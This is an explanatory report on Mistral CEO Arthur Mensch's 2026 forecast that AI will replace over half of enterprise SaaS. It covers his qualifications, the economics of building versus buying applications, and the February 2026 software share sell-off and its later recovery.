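# Arthur Mensch's forecast that AI will replace over half of enterprise software, and the warning about concentrated power

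## What Mensch said in New Delhi, and the terms needed to understand it

Enterprise software is the software that organisations use to run their work, such as sales, payroll, purchasing and accounting systems. Companies now rent much of it by subscription as software as a service (SaaS), which the vendor runs on its own servers and employees use over the internet. On 18 February 2026, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral AI, told the American broadcaster CNBC in New Delhi that more than half of the SaaS that companies currently buy will shift to AI. In a speech there the next day, he warned against leaving power over AI in the hands of a few corporations, as Business Today's *AI Will Change How The Economy Is Run* (2026) reported.

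The Indian government was hosting the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Mensch spoke to CNBC at India Accelerates, an event on the sidelines, according to OODA Loop's *More than 50% of enterprise software could switch to AI*, which reproduces the opening of CNBC's report. Software shares had already fallen sharply that month, and CNBC presented his forecast as one more reason for investors to worry.

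ITPro's *AI is making us able to develop software* quotes Mensch's forecast that "more than half of what's currently being bought by IT in terms of SaaS" would "shift". He presented this as an estimate, beginning with "I would say". The forecast's meaning depends largely on what "shift" means and what counts as SaaS, so this section defines those terms first.

### One purchasing department

At a hypothetical manufacturer, an engineer needs 500 valves. She files a request, her manager approves it, a buyer in the purchasing department picks a supplier and sends the order, the valves arrive, and a clerk checks the invoice against the order before the company pays.

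A system of record is the database where the company keeps the authoritative list of its suppliers, the orders it has placed and the money it owes. If a buyer's spreadsheet shows a different amount owed to the valve maker, the company uses the figure in the system of record. Auditors check it, and other programs draw their data from it.

A second program, called a workflow application, carries the request from the engineer to the manager to the buyer, sends reminders, and blocks any order that exceeds the budget. It reads supplier details from the system of record and writes the finished order back into it. Our manufacturer rents its workflow application from a firm that makes software only for purchasing departments. A product like this, made for one industry or business function, is called vertical SaaS.

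The vendor charges by the seat, that is, for each employee with an account. With 200 seats at €50 a month each, the manufacturer pays €120,000 a year, and ordering more valves hardly changes that.

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model carries out a multi-step task by using other software. In the purchasing department, an agent could read the engineer's request, look up approved valve suppliers, compare their prices, draft the order and send it to the manager. TechRadar's *The three forces reshaping the future of enterprise SaaS*, an August 2026 opinion piece by Stuart Mears and Bill Wilson, describes the older habit that agents disrupt, in which people logged into their employer's cloud application to process an invoice or manage a workflow. An agent can still use that application. But if 150 of the 200 employees no longer need to open it, the manufacturer can cut its seats to 50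 and its bill to €30,000. The vendor then loses three quarters of its revenue from this customer, even though the customer still uses the product.

The manufacturer can run the agent on either a closed or an open-weight model. With a closed model, the department sends its text to the developer, or to a host the developer has licensed, and gets an answer back. An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download; Fortune (2025) calls them the model's "core 'brain'". The manufacturer could run such a model on its own machines, which would keep its supplier prices in-house, or on rented ones. Developers usually charge for a hosted model by the token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. A long contract therefore costs more to process than a one-line request, and the bill depends on the amount of work done rather than on headcount, as the old bill did.

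### What "shift to AI" leaves open

Most headlines used a stronger verb than Mensch did. CNBC wrote that AI could replace the software, ITPro's headline used "supplanted", and dev.ua's *Mistral AI CEO predicts that AI will "kill" over 50%* went furthest. Replacement would mean that the manufacturer cancels its €120,000 subscription and runs its own program, built on an AI model. It could also keep the subscription, have an AI agent use the software, and pay for fewer seats. Or the vendor could add an agent to its product and charge for it, so the money would shift to AI but stay with the vendor. Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business AWS, expects a good deal of this last outcome. ITPro quotes him as saying that the larger SaaS providers "have an inside track to winning that business", provided they keep innovating.

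The rest of the interview does lean towards replacement. Mensch said that Mistral could build in days the kind of application that would once have required vertical SaaS. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Mistral's Mensch Pitches Open-Source AI as Key to Digital Sovereignty* quotes him on companies "getting rid of certain things that they bought 20 years ago". The reporters therefore did not invent the idea of replacement, but they applied it to all of the "more than half", which Mensch's sentence does not do.

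The forecast covers SaaS, but twenty years ago companies mostly bought software licences and installed the programs on their own servers. A manufacturer that retires one of those programs is replacing enterprise software but not SaaS.

Mensch didn't specify how to measure half of enterprise software. "Bought" suggests money, so a share of spending is the natural reading, but the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose the manufacturer rents ten products for €1 million a year. Its accounting system, a system of record, costs €600,000, and nine workflow applications cost €400,000 in total. If it drops all nine applications, Mensch's forecast holds by number of products, which falls 90%, but not by spending, which falls 40%.

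The word "currently" also fixes the starting point at what companies were buying in February 2026. AI could replace half of those purchases while the vendors' total sales rise, if the vendors sell enough new products. A software company's growth therefore does not refute the forecast, and a fall in its sales confirms it only if AI caused the decline.

Mensch didn't say when this would happen either. TechRadar's *AI is making us able to develop software* has "soon" in its headline, while ITPro wrote "ultimately" and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East wrote "eventually". Sam Adler pointed out in *Mistral AI Chief Predicts AI Will Replace Half of Enterprise Software Market* (2026) that Mensch had not said whether the change would take two years or ten, and that the move from companies' own servers to the cloud took most of a decade. Without a date, a single year's figures can't prove the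 forecast wrong, but they can show whether spending is moving in the direction Mensch described, and how fast.

### The two conditions

Mensch attached two qualifications, and the shorter versions of the story tend to drop them.

One requirement is that a company must have the "right infrastructure", which ITPro explains as the means to plug internal data into AI systems so that the company can build applications on top. An AI application can approve the valve order only if it can find out who the approved suppliers are, what the valves cost last time, how much budget remains and who may sign. If this information is spread across four spreadsheets and a buyer's memory, the application has nothing reliable to work from. TechRadar lists further requirements, including clean data, good security and skilled staff, and says that companies struggle with all of them. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO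 warns closed AI models give providers 'immense leverage'* reported that in July 2026 Mensch called access control a hazard in its own right, because AI models are very good at surfacing information that employees were never meant to see. An old purchasing application hides the directors' expenses from the engineer because it has no screen that shows them to her, but a model with access to the whole database needs explicit rules to keep them hidden.

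Mensch knew that many companies were far from meeting this condition. At Davos in January, a month before the forecast, he had said that companies which boast of adopting AI quickly often have difficulties in private, according to Axios' *"There's a little more friction" as businesses race to adopt AI* (2026). It is unclear whether "more than half" refers to all companies, assuming they get their data in order, or only to the purchases of those that already have, which would be a much smaller claim.

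Mensch's other qualification is that systems of record are "not going to change". Despite its headline, Dev.ua also reports that accounting and data storage systems will stay as the foundation on which AI will work. For the manufacturer, this means the valve order still ends up in the accounting system, whether a buyer, a workflow application or an agent enters it.

With this exemption for systems of record, AI can replace more than half of what companies spend on SaaS only if other software makes up more than half of that spending. At our manufacturer, the accounting system takes 60% of the budget, so AI could replace at most 40%, however good it becomes. Real companies will differ, and systems of record are hard to separate from other software in practice because large vendors often sell the database and the workflow on top of it as one subscription.

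A system of record can also survive without its vendor doing well. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, argued during the February sell-off that AI systems would become heavy users of enterprise applications. The Information replied that this would not necessarily keep the largest system-of-record products growing. The reply is plausible partly because of seat pricing. An agent can do the work of many account holders, so a vendor that charges per account would have to find something else to charge for.

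### What Mistral sells, and what it would gain

Mensch has a commercial interest in his forecast, because his company, Mistral, sells what a business would need to act on it. He founded Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. Its products include Studio, for building and running AI agents and applications; Forge, for training custom models; Vibe, an agent for long tasks; and computing capacity in its own data centres. Mistral is best known for open-weight models, but it also earns money from closed ones, according to Fortune. In a June CNBC interview, *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), Mensch said that enterprise customers do not care about the chips, but want tools they can combine into business applications and the tokens to run them. If our manufacturer had cancelled its purchasing subscription and turned to Mistral, some of the €120,000 could have become Mistral's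 revenue.

Mensch told CNBC that "replatforming", his word for moving a company's IT from older purchased products to applications built on AI, was "a big opportunity for us". He said more than 100 enterprise customers had come to Mistral wanting to "maybe" change their systems. The Decoder, drawing on an interview Mensch gave the Financial Times a week before the summit, put Mistral's major enterprise customers at just over 100 in total. Either nearly all of them were thinking about replatforming, or Mensch was quoting the size of the customer list. In both cases, the figure counts interested companies and doesn't show how many had switched anything off.

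Mensch told the Financial Times in February that Mistral's annualised revenue run rate was above $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. A run rate is the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, so for a company growing this fast it is well above actual revenue over the past year. Forbes put Mistral's 2025 revenue at $200 million, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

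The targets for 2026 differ. Telecom Live's *French AI firm Mistral expects $1.2 billion in 2026 revenue* reported that in January Mensch expected revenue above €1 billion, or about $1.2 billion, for the year. The Decoder gives the February goal as $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, which describes the pace of revenue in December. The Forbes profile, published in April, gives a target of $80 million a month by December. That is $960 million a year, close to the February goal, but even a full year at that rate would bring in less than Mensch expected in January.

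Investors have been willing to pay for the growth. In September 2025 a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). A year later the company raised €3 billion more at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* and Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung Electronics led that round, which Mistral called the largest equity fundraising by any European technology company. Mistral's announcement also reports operations in 20 countries and more than 125 large enterprise customers, including Airbus and HSBC, but gives no revenue figure. Salesforce Ventures, the investment arm of a SaaS company whose business the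 forecast threatens, was one of the existing investors that put in more money.

Mensch could still be right, since a company that builds such applications sees early what customers ask for. But he supported his forecast to CNBC with Mistral's experience with its own customers, and in the published accounts he cited no survey or spending data for "more than half". Four months later, in the June interview, he was asked whether American cloud companies were spending too much on AI infrastructure. He answered that coding, where AI makes software developers more productive, was what was working and driving demand at that point.

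## A procurement application built in days in place of a subscription

Mensch gave a procurement workflow as an example, and ITPro quotes him as saying Mistral could build a custom application for it "in a couple of days".

Suppose the valve manufacturer wants to cancel its purchasing subscription and have its engineers file requests in its own application, while keeping its accounting system. Somebody has to connect the application to the accounting system, carry over the permissions, create the screens and rules, set up the model to operate other software, test the result on past orders, add approvals and logs, and maintain the application for years. AI has made some of this work much faster, but much of the rest takes about as long as before.

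### From the first connection to upkeep

The application needs a connector, software that signs in to the accounting system and reads and writes its data. A model can write that code quickly, but learning what the data mean takes longer. In Mad Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley*, Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's co-founder and technology chief, described an agent that needs five requests to other programs and three joins between database tables to work out how to answer an employee's question. He said the company should store what the agent learned for later agents but usually doesn't, so they have to repeat the work. If the database lists the wrong delivery terms for a supplier, an agent will check orders against them until a person corrects the entry.

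Permissions are harder to carry over than data. Lacroix worries about companies reusing agents as building blocks, because one agent may have access to confidential data while another publishes what it receives. At the manufacturer, an agent that reads negotiated discounts could pass them to an agent that updates a status page every engineer can open, even though neither agent has broken its own rules. AI can write the code that enforces permissions, but managers still have to decide who may see what.

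The estimate of "a couple of days" is most believable for the screens and the rules. A model can generate the request form, the approval page and the budget check from a description. Lacroix said Mistral had turned collections of Excel sheets into working Python applications. But the model can't supply a rule that nobody has written down. If orders above €10,000 need a second signature, coding that takes moments, but someone has to remember to mention the rule, which the subscription product already had in its settings.

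Next, the model acts by writing a structured request, such as "create an order for 500 valves from this supplier". An ordinary program, not the model, carries out the request in the accounting system and returns the result. Running this process thousands of times is much harder than demonstrating it once. Mistral AI's *Workflows for work that runs the business* (2026) lists the usual failures, including programs that stop without leaving a trace and long processes that fail after a network timeout. If the connection drops just after the supplier receives the order, a program that simply starts again will order another 500 valves.

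Mistral sells a product for this problem, called Workflows. Mistral AI's *What is Mistral Workflows?* explains that it records every completed step in an event history, so that when one process fails, another can resume from the last completed step. Mistral released it as a public preview on 27 April 2026, more than two months after Mensch's forecast, though it had been developing it with selected customers. In the launch post, Mistral describes building such a layer from scratch as "months of complex work" and promises that Workflows takes a company from an idea to production in days. So the short timetable depends on the customer already having that layer or renting it from Mistral. A manufacturer that rents it replaces its purchasing subscription with one from Mistral. The manufacturer keeps its data and business logic on its own machines, but Mistral hosts the part that coordinates the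 steps.

The manufacturer can test the application by running last year's orders through it and comparing the results with what its buyers did. A computer can run the orders cheaply, but a person has to check each mismatch to find out whether the application or the buyer made the mistake. The testing also has to be repeated when a better model appears. Lacroix said a company then has to build a new agent, run it on the same inputs and check that nothing has broken before using it. Software developers have had good tools for this for years, but he felt that the equivalent for AI "isn't there yet".

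Adding human approval to an application now takes very little programming. In Mistral's product, it takes one line of code. The workflow stops, notifies the reviewer and continues from the same point after the reviewer answers, using no computing power while it waits. The platform also includes logging. But the reviewer's time still costs as much as before, and a buyer who has to confirm every order gains little.

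The application needs upkeep from the day it goes live. The accounting system may be updated, a supplier may change its invoice format, a tax rule may change, or the employee who built the application may leave. A SaaS vendor spreads the cost of this work over all its customers, whereas the manufacturer has to pay for all of it. AI can write many of the fixes, but someone must notice the fault, check the fix and take responsibility for the result.

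Lacroix's interviewer remarked that much of this was engineering rather than model performance. "It's a lot of plumbing," Lacroix replied. He said most of the value would come after companies had set up their connections and made their data available. He guessed that this would take about a year, adding that he was not the most optimistic person.

### Ten weeks at a Danish wholesaler

A successful purchasing project shows how much work these jobs can involve. Lemvigh-Müller, a Danish wholesaler of steel, plumbing and electrical products, sends about 175,000 purchase orders a year to more than 2,000 suppliers. Around 60% of the confirmations come back as unstructured documents, often PDFs, which staff used to compare with the orders by hand. SAP, the German company whose business software the wholesaler runs on, published an account of how the work was automated.

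The work began when a project manager got ChatGPT to match one order confirmation with one order. In the finished system, one agent sorts incoming e-mails, a second extracts prices, quantities and delivery dates, and a third compares them with the order in SAP's database. The system processes matches automatically and flags the rest for a person. With help from the consultancy NTT DATA Business Solutions, the project went from first tests to live use in ten weeks, starting with only selected supplier inboxes. The wholesaler also found that it needed to correct some of its master data, including the terms that set who pays for shipping and who bears the risk.

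SAP's head of AI for the Nordics and Baltics called ten weeks "far from the norm", even though SAP had good reason to make this look easy. Ten weeks is quick for a business system but much longer than a couple of days, and this was one task within purchasing rather than a whole purchasing application.

Lemvigh-Müller expects to save manual work equivalent to three to four full-time employees, whom it plans to move to harder cases. SAP mentions no cancelled subscription in its account, and the agents run on SAP's own AI products. A company can therefore get a good return from this kind of project without replacing any of the enterprise software covered by Mensch's "more than half" forecast.

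### What Mistral has deployed

Among Mistral's named customers, CMA CGM, a shipping company with more than 155,000 employees, has the application closest to Mensch's example. When a container reaches a port, staff check data from several systems before deciding whether to release it to the next carrier. Mistral built an application that gathers and checks this data. Port workers still make the decision, because some containers are so valuable that, in Lacroix's words, "you can't really afford a mistake". Mistral AI's *CMA CGM and Mistral* (2026) lists this use alongside processing shipping documents and answering clients' requests, but gives no figures for time or money saved.

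Swiss Federal Railways is moving to new business software over five years, a change that affects 30,000 employees. SAP built a chatbot on a Mistral model to answer their questions, starting with 1,000 pilot users. Mistral AI's *SAP and Mistral* (2026) reports an estimated 80% fall in repetitive support queries. The chatbot helps employees learn enterprise software that the railway has bought, rather than replacing it. The same account, from April 2026, lists procurement automation as part of the "next phase".

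Other published results measure use. At Ardian, a French investment firm, a document-analysis platform doubled both its weekly users and the number of documents it processed, according to Mistral AI. Mistral AI also says that Workflows cuts the time an analyst spends checking a new banking customer's identity from hours to minutes, but it names no bank and publishes no error rate. Mistral AI's *Customers* lists 42 stories, and none of their headlines mentions a customer dropping a vendor's product. ActuIA's *EDF, BMW, Airbus* (2026) noted at the end of May that financial information about Mistral's agreements with those three companies remained limited.

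By then Mensch was also describing slower projects. On stage in Madrid with SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, he said that agents for managing public tenders were already live, and that the two companies were sending engineers and architects to customers "on site for months", according to the transcript of SAP's *Trusted European AI Agents with Mistral AI* (2026). He said that only SAP could bring the processes, data and workflows that run its customers' businesses. The data fits his exemption for systems of record, but he had said in February that Mistral could rebuild the workflows in days. Mensch had reason to praise SAP at a joint sales appearance, but the partnership itself suggests that Mistral finds it easier to build on SAP's processes than to recreate them.

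Mistral's sales chief, Marjorie Janiewicz, is more cautious than the forecast. In an interview with the investment firm Hg, summarized in *Marjorie Janiewicz of Mistral AI*, she argues that SaaS companies with proprietary data have a major advantage, provided they use AI to transform their products and not merely to automate tasks. She also supports MIT's claim that 95% of AI projects never reach production. According to the summary, the successful ones start with a single high-impact use, adapt a model with the company's own data and run where the regulated data already are. Mistral can produce a prototype in 48 hours, and it employs 400 engineers to turn prototypes into working systems.

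The 95% failure rate is useful to a company that sells those engineers' time. It counts projects, so it can be true even though a survey found that 59% of organisations moving forward with AI already had it in production: a company that starts twenty projects and finishes one has AI in production and a failure rate of 95%. Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 385 business decision-makers for that study, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Most firms using AI see little business value, survey*, and Appian, which sells process automation software, sponsored it. Only 16% of respondents reported a high degree of measurable value, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Projects need more of Lacroix's plumbing when systems are older, and 69% of respondents said that legacy systems limited their ability to spread AI across the organisation.

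### An illustrative three-year calculation

The following figures are illustrative. A firm with 500 users pays a subscription of $60 per user per month, which comes to $30,000 a month and $1.08 million over three years. It could build its own application for $150,000 and then pay for upkeep, including hosting, tokens, repairs and security checks.

| Case, over three years | Buying | Building | Cheaper |
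|---|---|---|---|
| 500 users, upkeep of $130,000 a year | $1,080,000 | $540,000 | Building |
| 500 users, upkeep of $430,000 a year | $1,080,000 | $1,440,000 | Buying |
| 50 users, upkeep of $130,000 a year | $108,000 | $540,000 | Buying |

At 500 users, building and subscribing cost the same when upkeep reaches $310,000 a year. If upkeep is $130,000, a company needs at least 250 users for building to pay off. The valve manufacturer, with 200 seats at a similar price, would do better to keep its subscription.

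Cheaper coding matters a great deal in the first case. If the application had cost $1 million to write, building it would have cost $1.39 million in total, more than the subscription. In the second case, cheaper coding doesn't change the outcome, because even if AI wrote the application for nothing, the company would still spend $1.29 million on upkeep, more than the vendor charges. Mensch's example concerns the $150,000. For a large company, the decision now depends mostly on the annual bill, which he did not discuss.

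The table also assumes that the project works. Suppose the company abandons nineteen attempts for each one it finishes, as the 95% figure implies. If it abandons each at the prototype stage, after spending $5,000, the nineteen failures add $95,000, and building is still much cheaper in the table's first case. If it spends the full $150,000 on each, they add $2.85 million. Prototypes that take 48 hours are therefore valuable even when most fail, provided the company is strict about abandoning failed projects at that stage.

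### What is known about the annual bill

Appian also commissioned the most direct recent evidence on upkeep. The research company Censuswide surveyed 200 AI decision-makers and IT leaders at large British businesses between 21 and 30 October 2026. According to Business Quarter's *AI software development creates mounting maintenance costs* (2026), 71% said that AI-assisted applications were faster to build but took longer to bring into production. The survey also found that 79% said they spent at least a tenth of their innovation budget on developing, integrating, maintaining or repairing isolated applications, which teams build outside the company's integrated systems.

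Shepherd (2026) reported in *Vibe-coded software has caused a technical debt explosion* that 96% of respondents expected AI-built applications to add to their technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts in today's software. More than half expected deploying, supporting and maintaining these applications to take at least 20% of their innovation budget within two years. Appian's chief executive, Matt Calkins, said that people get so excited about "free" software that they forget the risks.

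The survey in Appian's *New Survey Uncovers an "Aloneware" Crisis* (2026) criticises software that competes with Appian's own product, and the press release gives that software the unflattering name "aloneware". The 79% figure combines the cost of developing applications with the cost of repairing them, so it can't show how much companies spend on upkeep alone. It also concerns isolated applications, where one would expect the most trouble, and a system like Lemvigh-Müller's, which runs inside the company's main software, might have fewer problems. Nor do the published figures compare the expense with the subscriptions that the applications could replace. A company could spend 20% of its innovation budget on upkeep and still save money overall. The 71% figure is more informative because it matches what Mistral's own technology chief and launch post describe, even though Mistral has a commercial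 interest in the opposite conclusion.

Security is part of the cost, and a quick estimate can easily omit it. A SaaS vendor can test one product on behalf of thousands of customers. Shepherd notes that vibe-coded applications, which people make by describing what they want to an AI tool, tend to have their own code and their own mix of outside components, which makes them harder to secure and update. ITPro has also described security teams scrambling to catch flaws in AI-generated code that appears correct. In a purchasing application, for example, the approval button might disappear from the screen when an order exceeds the employee's limit, while the server still accepts the approval from anyone who sends it directly. A demonstration would not reveal this flaw. Since the application can commit the company's money, somebody has to test it as an attacker would, both initially and after each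 important change.

Running costs depend on how much work the agents do. Lacroix expects companies' token use to jump once agents run in the background without waiting for people to ask questions. As an illustration with invented prices, a company processing 100,000 order confirmations a year, roughly Lemvigh-Müller's volume, would pay $10,000 if each used 10 cents of tokens. If several agents reread the contract and checked one another's work, raising the cost to $1 per confirmation, the bill would be $100,000, most of the $130,000 that the cheaper case allows for all upkeep. Companies can limit this cost, for instance by using a small model to extract a document's text, which Lacroix said was often much cheaper than giving the whole page to a large one.

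A company that finds building too risky can still use the possibility to bargain with its vendor. In the first case in the table, the subscription would cost the same as building at $30 a user, so the customer has grounds to ask for half off. Or the customer could use agents to cut its seats by three quarters, as the valve manufacturer could. The subscription would then cost $270,000 over three years, and the customer could spend another $270,000 on the agents before building became cheaper.

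## The fall in software shares in February 2026

Software shares had been falling for weeks when Mensch gave CNBC his forecast on 18 February. Investors feared that customers would build their own applications or pay for fewer user licences, and some blamed the fall on a new product from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

### From a set of plug-ins to a sell-off

In mid-January Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that reads, analyses, edits and creates files on a user's computer, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (2026). On Friday 30 January it added plug-ins that adapt Cowork to particular jobs. Axios reported 11 in *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026), all open source so that companies could adapt them. The sales plug-in connects to a company's customer database, researches prospects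 and automates follow-ups. According to Wilbur's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* (2026), the legal plug-in reviews contracts, sorts non-disclosure agreements and drafts standard replies that fit a company's rules. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* also lists plug-ins for finance, marketing and customer support. Companies rent a lot of vertical SaaS for this kind of work.

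The selling became severe the following Tuesday, 3 February. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell nearly 18% during the session. The independent technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) put the fall at 15%. LegalZoom lost 19.7%, the British information company RELX 14% and its Dutch rival Wolters Kluwer about 13%. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.84%.

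Thomson Reuters gets about half its revenue from legal customers. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* described the tool as a threat to the company's workflow automation more than to its database. Mensch made the same distinction two weeks later when he exempted systems of record from his forecast.

Cowork can't explain the whole decline. Reuters reported that Thomson Reuters shares were down 33% for the year that Tuesday, so they had already lost about 18% before the session began. RELX shares had almost halved since their peak a year earlier. Thomson Reuters shares fell almost another 6% on Thursday, when the company published its results, as Balakrishnan reported in *Thomson Reuters shares plunge as it defends AI strategy* (2026).

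The fall also spread to companies that don't sell SaaS. By mid-February investors were selling shares in real estate services, which Evans (2026) called the latest "scare trade". In India, shares in Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) and Infosys fell. These two firms mainly sell the work of engineers who build, install and maintain software for clients. AI that writes code could reduce the hours they bill, but Mensch's "more than half" referred to SaaS, so the fall in their shares is weak evidence about his forecast.

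By the day of Mensch's interview, the iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF (IGV), a fund that holds American software shares, had fallen more than 20% since New Year, according to OODA Loop.

Six days later, Anthropic announced at an event that Cowork would connect directly to DocuSign, LegalZoom and Salesforce, the Law Gazette reported. The chief executive of Thomson Reuters joined a customer panel at the event, and RELX's legal business, LexisNexis, said it was integrating Anthropic's legal plug-in. Within three weeks, several of the companies that investors had expected Anthropic to harm were working with it.

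### Why a share can fall before any customer leaves

The plug-ins had been out for four days when Thomson Reuters had its worst session, far too short a time for law firms to cancel many subscriptions. But a share is a claim on all the cash a company will produce for its owners, including cash due decades from now. If that cash grows at a steady rate, a simple formula gives its value today:

value = next year's cash flow ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

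The discount rate is the annual return that investors demand for waiting and for taking risk. A software vendor that will produce €100 million next year, with a discount rate of 10% and expected growth of 5%, is worth €100 million divided by 0.05 (the discount rate minus the growth rate), or €2 billion. If investors cut their growth estimate to 3%, they divide by 0.07 instead, and the value falls by about 29% to €1.43 billion, although the vendor still has every customer and will still produce €100 million next year.

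Such a small change matters so much because, at 5% growth, about 63% of the €2 billion comes from cash due more than ten years from now. Nobody in February 2026 knew how companies would buy software in 2036, and Cowork gave investors a reason to reconsider their expectations.

The same fall can also happen if investors keep the growth estimate at 5% but demand a 12% return because the future looks riskier, since they again divide by 0.07. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the investment firm Schroders, gave Reuters both reasons. He said fast progress in AI made long-term valuations harder to defend, and that companies able to do more with fewer staff threatened the practice of charging per user.

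The formula assumes constant growth for ever, which no company achieves, and it doesn't show whether investors have guessed well. Investors may also react to the same news more than once. Evans worked at an investment bank during the dotcom crash and remembers shares falling 10% or 15% on a story, then falling again six weeks later when a version of it reappeared. Mensch was repeating a fear that investors had already acted on, so any further drop in share prices after his remark would be weak evidence of new information.

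### The replies, and who gained from them

Matt Garman of AWS said "much of the fear is overblown". AWS rents computing power both to SaaS vendors and to companies that build their own applications, so its business can grow either way, and he has little reason to alarm the vendors among his customers.

*Everyone Declared Software Dead in April* (Ehsan, 2026) makes a good case that established vendors have the advantage. The vendor's system already holds a customer's data, permissions and audit history, and the vendor can add AI to an existing contract, while a challenger has to win one first. SAP's partnership with Mistral fits this pattern. But this advantage helps the vendor keep the customer more than it protects the vendor's income, since the valve manufacturer could keep the product and still pay for 150 fewer seats.

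Jensen Huang of Nvidia expected agents to use enterprise software heavily. More agents also increase demand for Nvidia's chips, whoever owns the software. Whether the vendor benefits from that use depends on what it charges. If the manufacturer's agents process 20,000 orders a year, the vendor would have to charge €4.50 an order to recover the €90,000 it lost on those seats. It could charge that only if rivals charged as much and building an application cost the manufacturer more.

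Ali Ghodsi runs Databricks, whose platform companies use to store and analyse data and to build AI applications. ITPro counts him among the executives trying to calm the panic, but also notes that Mensch's exemption for systems of record echoed Ghodsi's comments. Both men would gain if companies kept their databases and changed the applications on top. Investors have been less sure that systems of record are safe. QuickBooks, Intuit's accounting product, is a system of record for small businesses. In August Intuit's shares fell 12% as fears spread from its tax software to QuickBooks, according to a headline in 24/7 Wall St.'s *IGV Archives*.

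A panel at the New Delhi summit also discussed whether AI agents were fundamentally disrupting SaaS. Digital India's *Industry Leaders Discuss Impact of AI Agents on SaaS and Enterprise Services* lists the speakers as Salil Parekh of Infosys, K. Krithivasan of TCS, C. Vijayakumar of HCL Technologies and Arundhati Bhattacharya of Salesforce India. The government notice doesn't record their answers. Bhattacharya's company sells SaaS, and the other three sell the labour of installing and adapting enterprise software. Those three could lose work if AI writes the code, or gain it if thousands of companies need help connecting agents to old systems, as Lemvigh-Müller did. The notice lists no customers on the panel, though customers will decide whether to renew.

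Evans sells none of these products and made a more detailed case. He argues, among other things, that a company needs everyone to follow the same process, so it can't have each employee inventing an inventory system with a chatbot. This is a strong reply to the idea that a lawyer or supply chain manager will simply ask Claude to do the job, but it is much weaker against Mensch's example, in which the company builds one purchasing application for everybody.

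Evans also argued that most users of successful software had not noticed the problem it solved, and could not have worked out what should happen on every screen. This matters for new kinds of software, but a company replacing a product it has used for ten years can copy much of what that product does, and its staff know which parts they never use. The company still has to account for the unwritten rules and maintain the software, but it does not have to invent the process.

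Evans expected trouble for vendors because writing software would become about ten times cheaper and new competitors would appear. Profit margins could change even if hardly anyone gave up enterprise software. In that case, the investors who sold in February could have been right about the shares even if Mensch was wrong that AI would replace over half of enterprise software.

### From the April low to December

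The S&P 500 software and services index fell more than 26% from late January to its low in April, but by 6 October it had recovered to its highest level since November 2025 (Sunil, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*, 2026). The IGV fund followed a similar path. The June price below comes from FinancialContent's *iShares S&P Software Index Fund (NYSE:IGV) Stock Quote*, the August price from 24/7 Wall St. and the October price from Ehsan. The April and start-of-year prices are calculated from Ehsan's percentages.

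| Date in 2026 | Price of one IGV share | Change since the start of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 13 April | $78.69 | −26% |
| 30 June | $90.21 | −15% |
| 26 August | $101.85 | −4% |
| 12 October | $111.31 | +5% |

Part of the recovery came from money leaving chip shares. Constantin's *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days* (2026) described investors moving into software in early July, and International Business Times' *Wall Street's AI Trade Just Flipped. Software Stocks Climb As Chips Fall* (2026) reported the same shift in late August. Opinion was still unsettled. Ehsan's *Investors Pulled $700 Million From IGV Hours Before Snowflake Reignited Software* (2026) reported that investors withdrew the money in a single session, before the data company Snowflake published strong results.

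Analysts also raised their forecast for the sector's earnings growth in 2026, from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% by October. That raised expected 2026 earnings by about 6%, whereas IGV rose 41% from its April low. The fund and the index hold somewhat different companies, but the gap is so large that Ehsan must be broadly right that investors were mostly paying more for each dollar of expected profit. In the example above, raising the growth estimate from 3% back to 5% increases the vendor's value by 40%. A change in investors' expectations for the distant future could therefore have produced almost the whole rebound, just as it could have produced the fall.

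In late September software shares rose while yields on long-dated US government bonds were at their highest in nearly two decades, as Moadel reported in *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides* (2026). Higher yields usually raise the discount rate and lower share prices, so lower interest rates don't explain the rise. Investors must have become more hopeful about growth or less worried about risk.

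The autumn fall in AI shares was separate from the one in February, when investors sold software shares because they feared AI would do too much of the work of software. In November they mainly sold chip makers, partly because the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections raised fears of a political reaction against data centres. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, dropped more than 20% below its peak, but software shares held up fairly well. Late in the month the S&P 500's software shares were slightly down for the year and a little ahead of its chip shares, according to *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article that the newspaper Al Bayan ran in Arabic.

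The trouble with data centres may even have helped software shares hold up in November. According to Sunil, Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management said the real test for software shares could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centre capacity might make AI coding a bigger threat. If companies build data centres more slowly, that test will come later.

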